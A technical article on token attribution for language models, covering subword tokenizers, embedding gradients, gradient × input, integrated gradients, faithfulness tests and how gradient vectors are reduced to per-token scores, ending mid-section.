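# Subword tokens and embedding gradients in token attribution

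## Tokens, embeddings and attribution scores

Token attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a language model's output. An attribution method gives each piece of the input text an attribution score, which measures how much that piece contributed to the output or can influence it. For example, when a model labels a film review as negative, the method scores every word or word fragment in the review. Software usually displays the scores by highlighting the text in stronger and weaker colours.

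Developers want these scores mainly for debugging. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which review classifiers built on the language model BERT learned to ignore most of a review whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this habit, but would see it if the scores highlighted the rating.

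Many attribution methods use the gradient, the set of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. A derivative requires an input that can change by tiny amounts, but text consists of separate symbols. These symbols are often fragments of words, so a whole word's score must often be computed from the scores of its fragments.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

Each entry in a model's fixed vocabulary is a token, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a special symbol. The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Earlier translation systems typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not represent anything outside the list. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm from 1994, to handle words outside the list. The adapted version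 starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. From a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it learns the units "low" and "er", so it can cut "lower", which is not in the dictionary, into those two pieces.

BERT uses a different tokenizer, WordPiece. As Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, it first splits the text at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it takes the longest prefix in its vocabulary, then does the same with the remainder. A "##" marks any piece that begins inside a word, so "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son". If any part of a word cannot be matched, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token.

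The Unigram tokenizer, which Kudo (2018) introduced in *Subword Regularization*, builds its vocabulary by starting with far more candidate pieces than it needs, estimating a probability for each, and repeatedly discarding the pieces whose removal would least reduce the likelihood of the training text. It splits new text into the sequence of pieces whose probabilities have the highest product.

Kudo also shows that the same vocabulary can segment a text in several ways, with at least five possible segmentations for "Hello World". Splitting the first word into "Hell" and "o" gives the token numbers 13586, 137 and 255 for the phrase, while splitting it into "H" and "ello" gives 320, 7363 and 255. A translation model treats the two sequences as different inputs.

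Models also differ in how they split the same word. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, give the example of Spanish "desagradable" ("unpleasant"). A BERT trained on Spanish keeps the word whole. Multilingual BERT, whose vocabulary is shared across 104 languages, splits it into "desa", "##grada" and "##ble". The word consists of the negative prefix "des-" and "agradable" ("pleasant"), but the model doesn't split it there, so no single piece carries either the negation or the pleasantness.

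Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word, so in attribution it determines how many separate scores a word starts out with, on average. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, explain that a fertility of 1 means that the vocabulary contains every word in the text. They also measure the share of words that are split, since a tokenizer might split few words but cut those into many pieces. In their comparison, multilingual BERT had about the same fertility as single-language models for English, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese, and a much higher one for Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish. A large vocabulary does not guarantee low fertility. XLM-R, a multilingual model with 250,000 vocabulary entries, averaged 1.319 tokens per English word in Zhao and Aletras's data, against 1.115 for an English BERT with 30,000.

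### From a token to a vector

Before a model can compute with a token, it converts the token to a vector called an embedding. If the token is number j in the vocabulary, its one-hot vector u is a column vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix E, learned in training, has one column per vocabulary entry, and the product E·u is column j, the token's embedding. For example, if E has the columns (2, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, 4) for a vocabulary of three tokens, then u = (0, 1, 0) gives the embedding (0, 3).

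Many models then add a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the text. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, write the result for place t as

e = E·u + p(t)

where p(t) comes from sines and cosines of different frequencies. Other models learn their position vectors, and some have none at the input and bring word order in later, inside the attention layers. Because p(t) is a fixed addition, the gradient with respect to the sum equals the gradient with respect to the token's own vector. Any method that multiplies the gradient by the input will nevertheless give different scores for the two.

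Differentiation works only after the embedding lookup. A derivative measures how fast the output changes as the input changes by smaller and smaller amounts, and a token's identity cannot change by a small amount. Moving from token 255 to token 256 replaces one vocabulary entry with another that may be unrelated, and no token lies between them. The components of an embedding are real numbers, and the operations in the layers that follow are differentiable almost everywhere, so the calculation is mathematically sound. Its meaning for language is less certain, because a slightly shifted embedding generally does not correspond to any token, and the model never receives such a vector in ordinary use. Using fractional values in the one-hot vector does not solve this problem, because they blend the columns of E into another point between tokens.

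### Gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients

Let f be the output under study, such as the model's score for the class "negative", and let x₁ to xₙ be the embeddings of the n tokens. The gradient at token i, written ∇ᵢf(x), lists the derivative of f with respect to every component of xᵢ, so it has as many numbers as the embedding itself. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, set out the usual ways to obtain a score from it:

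- Gradient norm: ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖, the length of the gradient.
- Gradient × input: ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ, the dot product of the gradient with the embedding.
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(b + α(x − b)) dα.

The last formula needs a baseline b, an input that stands for missing information, such as a row of zero vectors or mask tokens. The scores depend on the choice of baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual text. The method averages the gradients along this line and multiplies the average by the difference between the actual embedding and the baseline embedding.

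These formulas measure either sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is how a small change to a unit would affect the output, and contribution is the share of the output that the unit accounts for. Take the function f = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 20. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so the function is thirty times as sensitive to x₁. But x₁ contributes only 0.3 of the output of 2.3, while x₂ contributes the other 2. Bastings and Filippova classify the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, and gradient × input and integrated gradients as measures of contribution.

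They call contribution "saliency", which can be confusing because an older usage gives the name "Saliency" to the absolute value of the gradient, a measure of sensitivity. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on explaining vision models, follows the older usage.

Gradient × input gives exact contributions in the linear example, but it can fail badly when a function flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which proposed integrated gradients, illustrates the problem with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here x = 0. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the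 second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

That match between score and rise is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores of all units add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

For integrated gradients, completeness follows from elementary calculus. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes along the path is the sum over all tokens of ∇ᵢf · (xᵢ − bᵢ). Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in f, which therefore equals the sum of the scores. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, so a score of −0.2 means that the unit accounts for a fall of 0.2 in the output. *The (Un)reliability of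 saliency methods* (2017) uses completeness to distinguish attribution methods from plain gradients. By that standard, gradient × input is an attribution method only in special cases.

Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points, often between 20 and 300, so the sum is slightly wrong. The size of the error helps check the computation. In *Inseq*, a paper describing a software library for attribution, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) used enough points to keep the error below 0.05.

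Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how it is divided among the units. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path. The Shapley value, which averages a unit's effect over all orders in which the units could be added, assigns ½ to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective. Mathematicians have since found several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), however, each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

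### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution scores are faithful to the degree that they reflect what the model used, and plausible to the degree that they match what a human reader would expect. Scores can easily have one property without the other. A highlight on "unpleasant" in a negative review looks convincing, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on "3 out of 10". Bastings and Filippova argue that developers should care mainly about faithfulness, because the model they are trying to fix may not follow human intuition.

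Measuring faithfulness is hard because researchers rarely know what a model used. The common tests delete tokens and watch the prediction. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the top-scored tokens are gone, and sufficiency measures how well the probability holds up when only those tokens remain. In the version that Zhao and Aletras use, where p stands for the probability of the predicted class:

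comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without top tokens))

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(top tokens only))

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.7 without the top tokens and 0.8 on the top tokens alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.2 and sufficiency 0.9. That sufficiency score is misleadingly high if a blank input already yields 0.5, because keeping no tokens would score 0.6. Zhao and Aletras therefore rescale both measures against the blank input, which gives 0.5 for comprehensiveness and 0.75 for sufficiency. They also average over several cut-offs, normally the top 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and divide by the result for random attribution scores, so a value above 1 is better than chance. Other papers report sufficiency as the drop in probability itself, so lower is better.

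Deleting tokens produces text unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova warn that this alone may lower the probability. Deleting word pieces probably worsens this problem. For example, removing "##grada" from "desagradable" leaves "desa" and "##ble", which don't form a Spanish word.

Bastings and colleagues test attribution methods by inserting artificial tokens that determine the label into part of the training data, rather than by deleting tokens. They confirm that the trained model almost always predicts the label these tokens indicate, then check whether a method ranks them first. This comes closer to a ground truth, but only for the simple kinds of clue that the experimenters thought to insert.

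### From a text to a highlighted word

Highlighting "desagradable" by its attribution score involves several choices. The choice of model determines how the word is split, which gives one token in Spanish BERT and three in multilingual BERT. The output to differentiate can be the probability of a class or the raw score (the logit) from which the model computes that probability. The gradient is taken with respect to a vector on the input side, which may be the token's own embedding, its sum with the position vector, or the result of a later step such as layer normalisation, which centres a vector and rescales it to a fixed spread. An embedding in either model has 768 components, so the word has 768 derivatives in Spanish BERT and 2,304 in multilingual BERT.

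The derivatives for each token must then be reduced to one number. Bastings and colleagues count sixteen configurations of the three gradient methods, which vary in the norm or average used, the choice between logit and probability, and, for integrated gradients, two baselines and two path resolutions. For one film review and one BERT model, the gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer could not have determined from these scores whether the classifier was reacting to actors' names.

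Words split into several pieces still need an aggregation rule, the formula that merges the piece scores into a word score. Sarti and colleagues describe this step for "Explanation", which a tokenizer might cut into "Expl" and "anation". Their library can merge the two pieces' lists of derivatives before reducing the merged list to one number. The order affects the result. If the only non-zero derivatives are 1 in one piece and −1 in the same component of the other, adding the lists first gives a word score of 0, while taking their norms first and then adding gives 2. In a translation experiment with Turkish job titles, the same researchers used a simpler rule, keeping only the score of each title's first token. In multilingual BERT, that rule would give "desagradable" the score of its first token, "desa".

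## What the gradient at an embedding says about a token

The 768 derivatives at a BERT embedding describe how the output changes when that embedding moves slightly. They give information about tokens only when combined with token embeddings, and the choice of embeddings determines what the resulting number means.

### From the embedding back to the vocabulary

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* that gradients stop at the embedding layer, but mathematically the calculation can go one step further. The product E·u of the embedding matrix E and the one-hot vector u is still defined when the entries of u take values other than 0 and 1, so it has a derivative with respect to u.

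Let g be the gradient of the output f with respect to the embedding, and let eₖ be column k of E. Raising entry k of u by a small amount ε adds ε·eₖ to the embedding, which changes the output by about ε(g·eₖ). The derivative for entry k is therefore g·eₖ, and the full list of derivatives is

∂f/∂u = Eᵀg

The transpose is needed because the columns of E are token embeddings. In software that stores the embeddings as rows, the same product is the embedding matrix times g.

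With a vocabulary of 30,000, this product turns 768 derivatives into 30,000 numbers, one for every token that could stand at that place in the text. If the token there is a, its number is g·eₐ, which is gradient × input. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, note this identity and describe the dot product as the gradient of the "hot" entry, the 1 in the token's one-hot vector. This gradient describes the effect of raising that 1 slightly, say to 1.001, which would stretch the token's embedding in a way that no edit to the text can.

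### Swapping one token for another

Replacing token a with token b lowers entry a of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. If the derivatives stayed constant throughout, the output would change by

g·e_b − g·eₐ = g·(e_b − eₐ)

This is a first-order estimate, because it assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the new token.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this estimate to find small edits that make a text classifier fail. Here f is the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, and the units are characters. For each position, the method subtracts the derivative for the current character from the derivative for every alternative, then chooses the largest difference. Scoring all possible single-character replacements takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, while exact values would require a separate forward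 pass for each replacement. *OutFlip* (2021) applies the same formula to whole words to generate out-of-domain training sentences.

Suppose f is a film-review classifier's score for "positive", and its gradient at the embedding of the word "good" is g = (1, −2). The embedding of "good" is (2, 0.5) and that of "bad" is (−1, 1). The dot product of g with the embedding is 1·2 − 2·0.5 = 1 for "good" and 1·(−1) − 2·1 = −3 for "bad". Changing "good" to "bad" should therefore change f by about −3 − 1 = −4.

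The formula covers a swap at one position, so both words must have the same number of tokens. A longer replacement would shift every later token to the right. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat inserting a character as a series of replacements from that point to the end of the word. They add up the estimates and scale the total down according to the number of replacements. Inserting an extra word piece this way would require replacements all the way to the end of the text.

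### The zero vector as a replacement

Gradient × input also estimates the effect of a swap, with the zero vector as the replacement. Setting e_b = 0 gives g·(0 − eₐ) = −g·eₐ, so the output should fall by g·eₐ. The score of 1 for "good" therefore estimates how much the output would drop if the zero vector replaced the word's embedding.

The zero vector usually isn't any token's embedding, so it doesn't represent a neutral word or a gap in the text. Poerner and colleagues also test two methods that rerun the model: occlusion, which replaces words with zero vectors, and omission, which deletes them and shortens the text. Gradient × input approximates occlusion, whose results can differ from those of omission.

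A small model shows what changes when the replacement is a real token. Lopardo and colleagues derived the exact gradient for a classifier with a single attention layer. With one attention head, let αₜ be the attention weight on token t, sₜ the raw attention score behind that weight, and oₜ the output the model would give if all attention went to that token. Multiplying their gradient by the input vector gives

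gradient × input = αₜoₜ + αₜsₜ(oₜ − f)

The first term is the token's direct share of the output. The second is the effect of a change in the attention weights.

LIME replaces random sets of words with the "unknown" token and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, the LIME score of a word that occurs once is approximately 1.5(αₜoₜ − α′o′), where α′ and o′ are the corresponding values for the unknown token. If the direct shares of the word and the unknown token are both 0.6, LIME gives the word a score near zero. The first term of gradient × input is still 0.6, because it doesn't subtract the unknown token's share.

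### A shift that changes the scores but not the model

The zero vector has a further drawback: its position relative to the tokens can be arbitrary. In many models the first layer receives the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. Add c = (0, 1) to every token embedding in the example and subtract it from every position vector. Every sum stays the same, so the model computes the same function and g is still (1, −2). The scores, however, change:

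| Quantity | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "good" | (2, 0.5) | (2, 1.5) |
| Embedding of "bad" | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| g · "good" | 1 | −1 |
| g · "bad" | −3 | −5 |
| Swap estimate, "good" to "bad" | −4 | −4 |

After the shift, a highlighting tool would show "good" as evidence against a positive review instead of for one, although the model behaves identically. Each token's score changes by g·c = −2, and the position vector's score rises by 2 to compensate. The swap estimate stays the same because c cancels in the difference between two embeddings. The gradient usually differs between positions, so the shift can also change which word in a text ranks highest.

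*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* makes this argument for images. It compares two networks that classify handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Adjusting the biases in the second network's first layer cancels this difference, so both networks give the same outputs and the same gradient maps, but their gradient × input maps differ. A different shift makes a checkerboard pattern appear in the attribution for a digit. In a language model, the position vectors can cancel the shift, as the biases do in the second network.

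Other possible embedding values matter even though a trained model has definite ones, because the training data cannot determine how a constant is divided between token and position vectors. Every division gives the same predictions, so the division depends on the starting values and on any penalty for large weights.

The shift is possible in models that add learned position vectors at the input, such as BERT and GPT-2. GPT-2 also uses its token embeddings to compute the next-token logits, so the shift adds the same amount to every logit. This alters any single logit but leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the position vectors are fixed sines and cosines, the shifted model still computes the same function, but training could not produce it because its position vectors are no longer sines and cosines.

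Models that bring in word order only inside the attention layers, such as Llama, have no position vector to offset the shift. Layer normalisation can cancel one kind of shift, in which the same number is added to every component of every embedding. It subtracts the mean of a vector's components, so this shift doesn't change the output if every later layer receives its input through layer normalisation. The gradient then has no component in the direction of the shift, so gradient × input doesn't change either. RMSNorm, a common variant, doesn't subtract the mean, so it doesn't cancel this shift.

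Multiplying the gradient by the sum of the token and position vectors removes the dependence on the shift, but the score then includes the effect of position. Measuring each token against a reference that moves with the embeddings, such as another token's embedding, also removes the dependence. If the reference is the average of the embeddings of "good" and "bad", the two words score 2 and −2 both before and after the shift. Choosing the reference is the same problem as choosing a baseline for integrated gradients.

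### How accurate first-order estimates are

Two token embeddings may lie far apart, and the slope can change between them. Writing δ for e_b − eₐ, the true effect of a swap is

f(e_b) − f(eₐ) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the slope changes. If the middle term were +3 in the example, the corrected estimate would be −1 instead of −4.

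Ebrahimi and colleagues report how often their edits fooled the classifier, but not how close their estimates came to the true changes in loss. Most available measurements of this error come from research on the internal workings of language models. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one text, replace one internal vector with its value from a second text, and record the change in output. Attribution patching estimates that change as the gradient times the difference between the two vectors. When the two texts differ in one token, attribution patching at the embedding layer gives exactly the swap estimate. Results at later layers are only indirect evidence about tokens.

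In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with the true effects for attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | Change to the text | Combinations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient of an object | Two names swapped | 5 | 15–22% |
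| Completing a later year | One token replaced at random | 4 | 7–44% |
| Completing a fact | One token replaced at random | 5 | 42–69% |

The random replacements in factual sentences gave the largest errors, and they are also the edits most like swapping a word for an arbitrary vocabulary entry. But the same kind of replacement gave an error of only 7% for one model on the year task, so the type of edit alone doesn't determine the accuracy.

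Other comparisons vary even more. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimates for connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects. In the most extreme case, the output curve flattened out along the path, so the initial slope overestimated the effect. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, a 2026 study of robot-control models, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 for one model. For another it was 0.097, even after the authors excluded one group of edits.

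The evidence is mixed on whether early layers give the worst estimates. They might, because the gradient there has to pass through the whole network. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the vectors that enter each block of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching was already known to do badly. The first of these vectors is the sum of the token embedding and the position vector, so the test on it comes closest to the swap estimate. The researchers suspected that layer normalisation was causing the poor estimates and removed it by retraining the model. The estimates did not improve. The average gain across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

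Zhang and Wang found that in GPT-2 the curvature changed fastest in the first layer. Their measure of this change had a median of 0.065 there, 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle of the network and 0.0001 in the last layer. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend. In the robot-control model with the poor correlation, the estimates tracked the true effects reasonably well in early layers and fell increasingly short in later ones.

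Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the response of the layers after the patched vector, which for an embedding means the whole network. The local curvature of the patched component had almost no correlation with the curvature that produced the error. They tested a correction that adds the ½ δᵀHδ term. On the name task, it reduced GPT-2's error from 18% to 12%, and recalculating it at five points along the path reduced the error to 3%. For Pythia-410M, applying the correction once raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the step was too large for a quadratic approximation, and recalculating it at five points only brought the error down to 18%.

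A linear formula can still work well with coefficients other than the exact gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass to treat attention weights, normalisation scales and parts of the activation functions as constants. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers on the name task, this raised the correlation with true effects from 0.006, under ordinary attribution patching, to 0.956. Both methods multiply a set of coefficients by the same difference between vectors, so ordinary attribution patching did poorly here because it used the exact gradient.

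### What a local estimate is good for

An estimate of a swap's effect can be wrong in size and still rank the candidate swaps usefully. Ebrahimi and colleagues needed only a short list of promising edits, and they recalculated the gradient after each edit. By changing at most 10% of the characters, they made a news classifier give a wrong answer with at least 0.9 confidence for more than 90% of the texts.

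Directions that lead to real characters were also more useful for training than arbitrary ones. The attack succeeded against normally trained classifiers 98% of the time. Training on texts with real character replacements reduced this to 69%, while training with noise added to the embeddings reduced it only to 87%.

The success with characters doesn't carry over directly to words, because changing "good" to "bad" should change the classification. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. With these limits, they found 41 successful examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

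Researchers can also screen with the estimates and then check the doubtful ones. To find these, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the first-order estimate, which gives 3/4 = 0.75 in the example above. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, and these included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so most of the flags were false alarms. Screening by the first-order estimate alone can also miss important components. One GPT-2 attention head ranked 27th by estimate but 7th by true effect.

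These uses treat the gradient as a measure of sensitivity. The value of −4 estimates how much the review's score would change if "good" became "bad". It doesn't measure the share of the score that "good" accounts for, but a developer looking for influential edits doesn't need that share. The developer can check the estimate by making the edit and running the model again. Gradient × input is harder to defend this way because it estimates the effect of replacing an embedding with a zero vector, and no edit to the review's text does that.

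## Turning a gradient vector into one score per token

A highlighting tool needs one number per token, but the gradient at a BERT embedding has 768 components. Researchers reduce this vector to a score in at least five ways. These methods can rank the same tokens in opposite orders, and tests give conflicting results about which ranking is more faithful.

### Five reductions

Let g be the gradient at a token's embedding e, each with d components. The usual reductions are:

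- Mean: (g₁ + … + g_d) / d
- L1 norm: |g₁| + … + |g_d|
- L2 norm: √(g₁² + … + g_d²)
- Dot product (gradient × input): g₁e₁ + … + g_d e_d
- Elementwise norm: √((g₁e₁)² + … + (g_d e_d)²)

Bastings et al. trace the L1 norm to Li et al. (2016), the L2 norm to Poerner et al., among others, and the dot product to Denil et al. Pezeshkpour et al. (2021) used the mean. In *GlobEnc* (2022), Modarressi, Fayyaz et al. used the elementwise norm as the standard for judging their attribution method on BERT.

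Papers use the names inconsistently. Modarressi and colleagues call the elementwise norm a form of "gradient × input", a name most papers use for the dot product. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, use "L2 norm" for the sum of squares without the root. Leaving out the root or using a sum instead of a mean doesn't change the ranking of tokens, but using the elementwise norm instead of the dot product can change it completely.

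Moving the embedding by v changes the output by about g·v, and four of the reductions measure the effect of a particular small move. The mean is the effect of adding 1/d to every component. The L2 norm is the largest effect of any move of length 1, because g·v is greatest when v points along g. The L1 norm is the largest effect when each component can move by up to 1. The dot product is the estimated drop in output when the zero vector replaces the embedding. The elementwise norm combines the components' separate contributions to the dot product without letting positive and negative ones cancel, so it doesn't correspond to a single move.

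### Sign, completeness and rotation

| Reduction | Keeps a sign | Supports completeness | Survives a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | No | No |
| L1 norm | No | No | No |
| L2 norm | No | No | Yes |
| Dot product | Yes | For some functions | Yes |
| Elementwise norm | No | No | No |

A sign is useful when a developer wants to know whether a word counted for or against a label. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, the mean, the two gradient norms and gradient × input all gave "questionable" a large score in a sentiment classifier, but only gradient × input showed that the word's contribution was negative. The mean can also be negative, but its sign depends on the directions of the embedding axes, which have no fixed meaning.

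The mean and the gradient norms can't satisfy completeness in general, because they ignore how far the embedding is from a baseline. The tokens' dot products add up to f(x) − f(0) if the output is linear in the embeddings, but usually not otherwise. Integrated gradients keeps completeness by summing over each token's components at the end. Taking a norm instead would lose completeness, while taking a mean would only divide every score by d and leave the ranking unchanged.

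Rotation matters because a model's embedding axes can be arbitrary. An LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one token at a time, begins by multiplying each embedding by a weight matrix W. Suppose a rotation matrix Q turns every embedding e into Qe, and WQᵀ replaces W. The product is then

(WQᵀ)(Qe) = We

so the model computes the same function as before. The gradient becomes Qg. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the L2 norm and the dot product stay the same, but the other three scores generally change. BERT has less of this freedom, because layer normalisation rescales each component separately.

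Suppose token A has gradient (3, −3) and embedding (1, 1), and token B has gradient (1, 1) and embedding (2, 1). The last two columns show the scores after a 45-degree clockwise rotation of the embedding space.

| Reduction | A | B | A, rotated | B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| L1 norm | 6 | 2 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| L2 norm | 4.24 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Dot product | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
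| Elementwise norm | 4.24 | 2.24 | 0 | 3 |

Before the rotation, all three norms rank A first, while the mean and the dot product rank B first. The output is very sensitive to A's embedding, but that embedding is at right angles to the gradient, so shrinking the embedding slightly has no first-order effect. After the rotation, the elementwise norm ranks B first, and A's mean score changes from neutral to evidence against the output, although the model behaves identically.

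### Recovering planted tokens

The planted-token experiments of Bastings and colleagues compare the reductions where the important tokens are known. They used three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. In each, they planted one of three shortcuts, which gives nine combinations:

- Single token: one token determines the label.
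- Token in context: a token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the order of two tokens determines the label.

The planted tokens were new vocabulary entries, and the added examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put one of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token was informative alone. BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets averaged over 99.9% accuracy on test texts with shortcuts, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance.

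Precision here is the fraction of the top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives the range across the three datasets.

| Model and reduction | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, mean | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 |
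| BERT, dot product | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LSTM, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| LSTM, dot product | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

For BERT, the L2 norm scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations. Its lowest score, 0.87, was for the token-in-context shortcut in full film reviews. The L1 norm gave the same scores. LIME scored between 0.59 and 1.00 using 3,000 altered copies of each text, whereas the L2 norm needs only one backward pass.

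For the LSTM, the dot product found every single-token shortcut and did better than the L2 norm on most of the two-token ones. The exception was the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews, where a developer would have to read down to position 212 on average to find both tokens with the dot product, but only to position 22 with the L2 norm.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry vectors past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but didn't test this. The dot product's poor results on BERT may come from embedding length and layer normalisation.

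Layer normalisation probably also explains why the mean failed. BERT applies it directly to the sum of the token and position vectors. Layer normalisation cancels any constant added to every component of this sum, so the derivatives with respect to those components add up to zero. If Bastings and colleagues took the gradient with respect to this sum, the true mean was zero for every token, and the scores were only rounding error.

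Their results fit this explanation. By the chain rule, the gradient of a probability p is the gradient of its logit times p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every token, so switching from logits to probabilities shouldn't change the ranking. The switch made no difference to the norms or the dot product on BERT, but it lowered the mean's precision from 0.38 to 0.34 on one combination.

The mean also ranked the single planted token first in about 40% of full reviews, but the token's average position was 132 or worse. Rounding error would produce this pattern if it were largest for the planted token and had a random sign, because the token would then often rank either first or near the bottom.

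### Integrated gradients in the same test

Bastings and colleagues ran integrated gradients with three baselines and always used a dot product to reduce the result to one score per token. The second baseline was BERT's mask token or the LSTM's "unknown" token, and the third was the padding token that fills out short texts. The table gives the range of precision over all nine combinations, using logits.

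| Baseline | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Mask or unknown token | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Padding token | 0.14–0.79 | 0.67–1.00 |

Integrated gradients with the zero baseline had the same precision as gradient × input on BERT in all nine cases. The mask-token baseline was usually better, but its results were still well below those of the L2 norm in most cases. Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 made little difference.

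Unlike the simpler methods, integrated gradients gave different results for logits and probabilities. The factor p(1 − p) changes along the path, so some points get more weight than others. With the mask baseline, using probabilities lowered BERT's precision to between 0.27 and 0.80.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues had reported much worse results, with 12–13% accuracy at finding single-token shortcuts in SST2. They used the mean for both plain and integrated gradients, and Bastings and colleagues blame the low accuracy on these configurations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mean of the plain gradient reached 0.41–0.43 when Bastings and colleagues tested single-token shortcuts in SST2 themselves.

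The results in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* led *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) to adopt the L2 norm for BERT. Those results come from one trained model and one run per configuration, all for English texts with two possible labels. The gap between the L2 norm and the other reductions on BERT is large and consistent enough that chance is an unlikely cause, but small differences in the tables may not be reliable.

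### Other tests on classifiers

Sushil and colleagues also found that the dot product worked best on LSTMs. They built medical documents from sentences in real clinical notes and labelled each one "septic" or "non-septic" by a fixed rule. A document was septic if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. The correct attribution for each document was therefore the infection and inflammation terms and any words that negated them.

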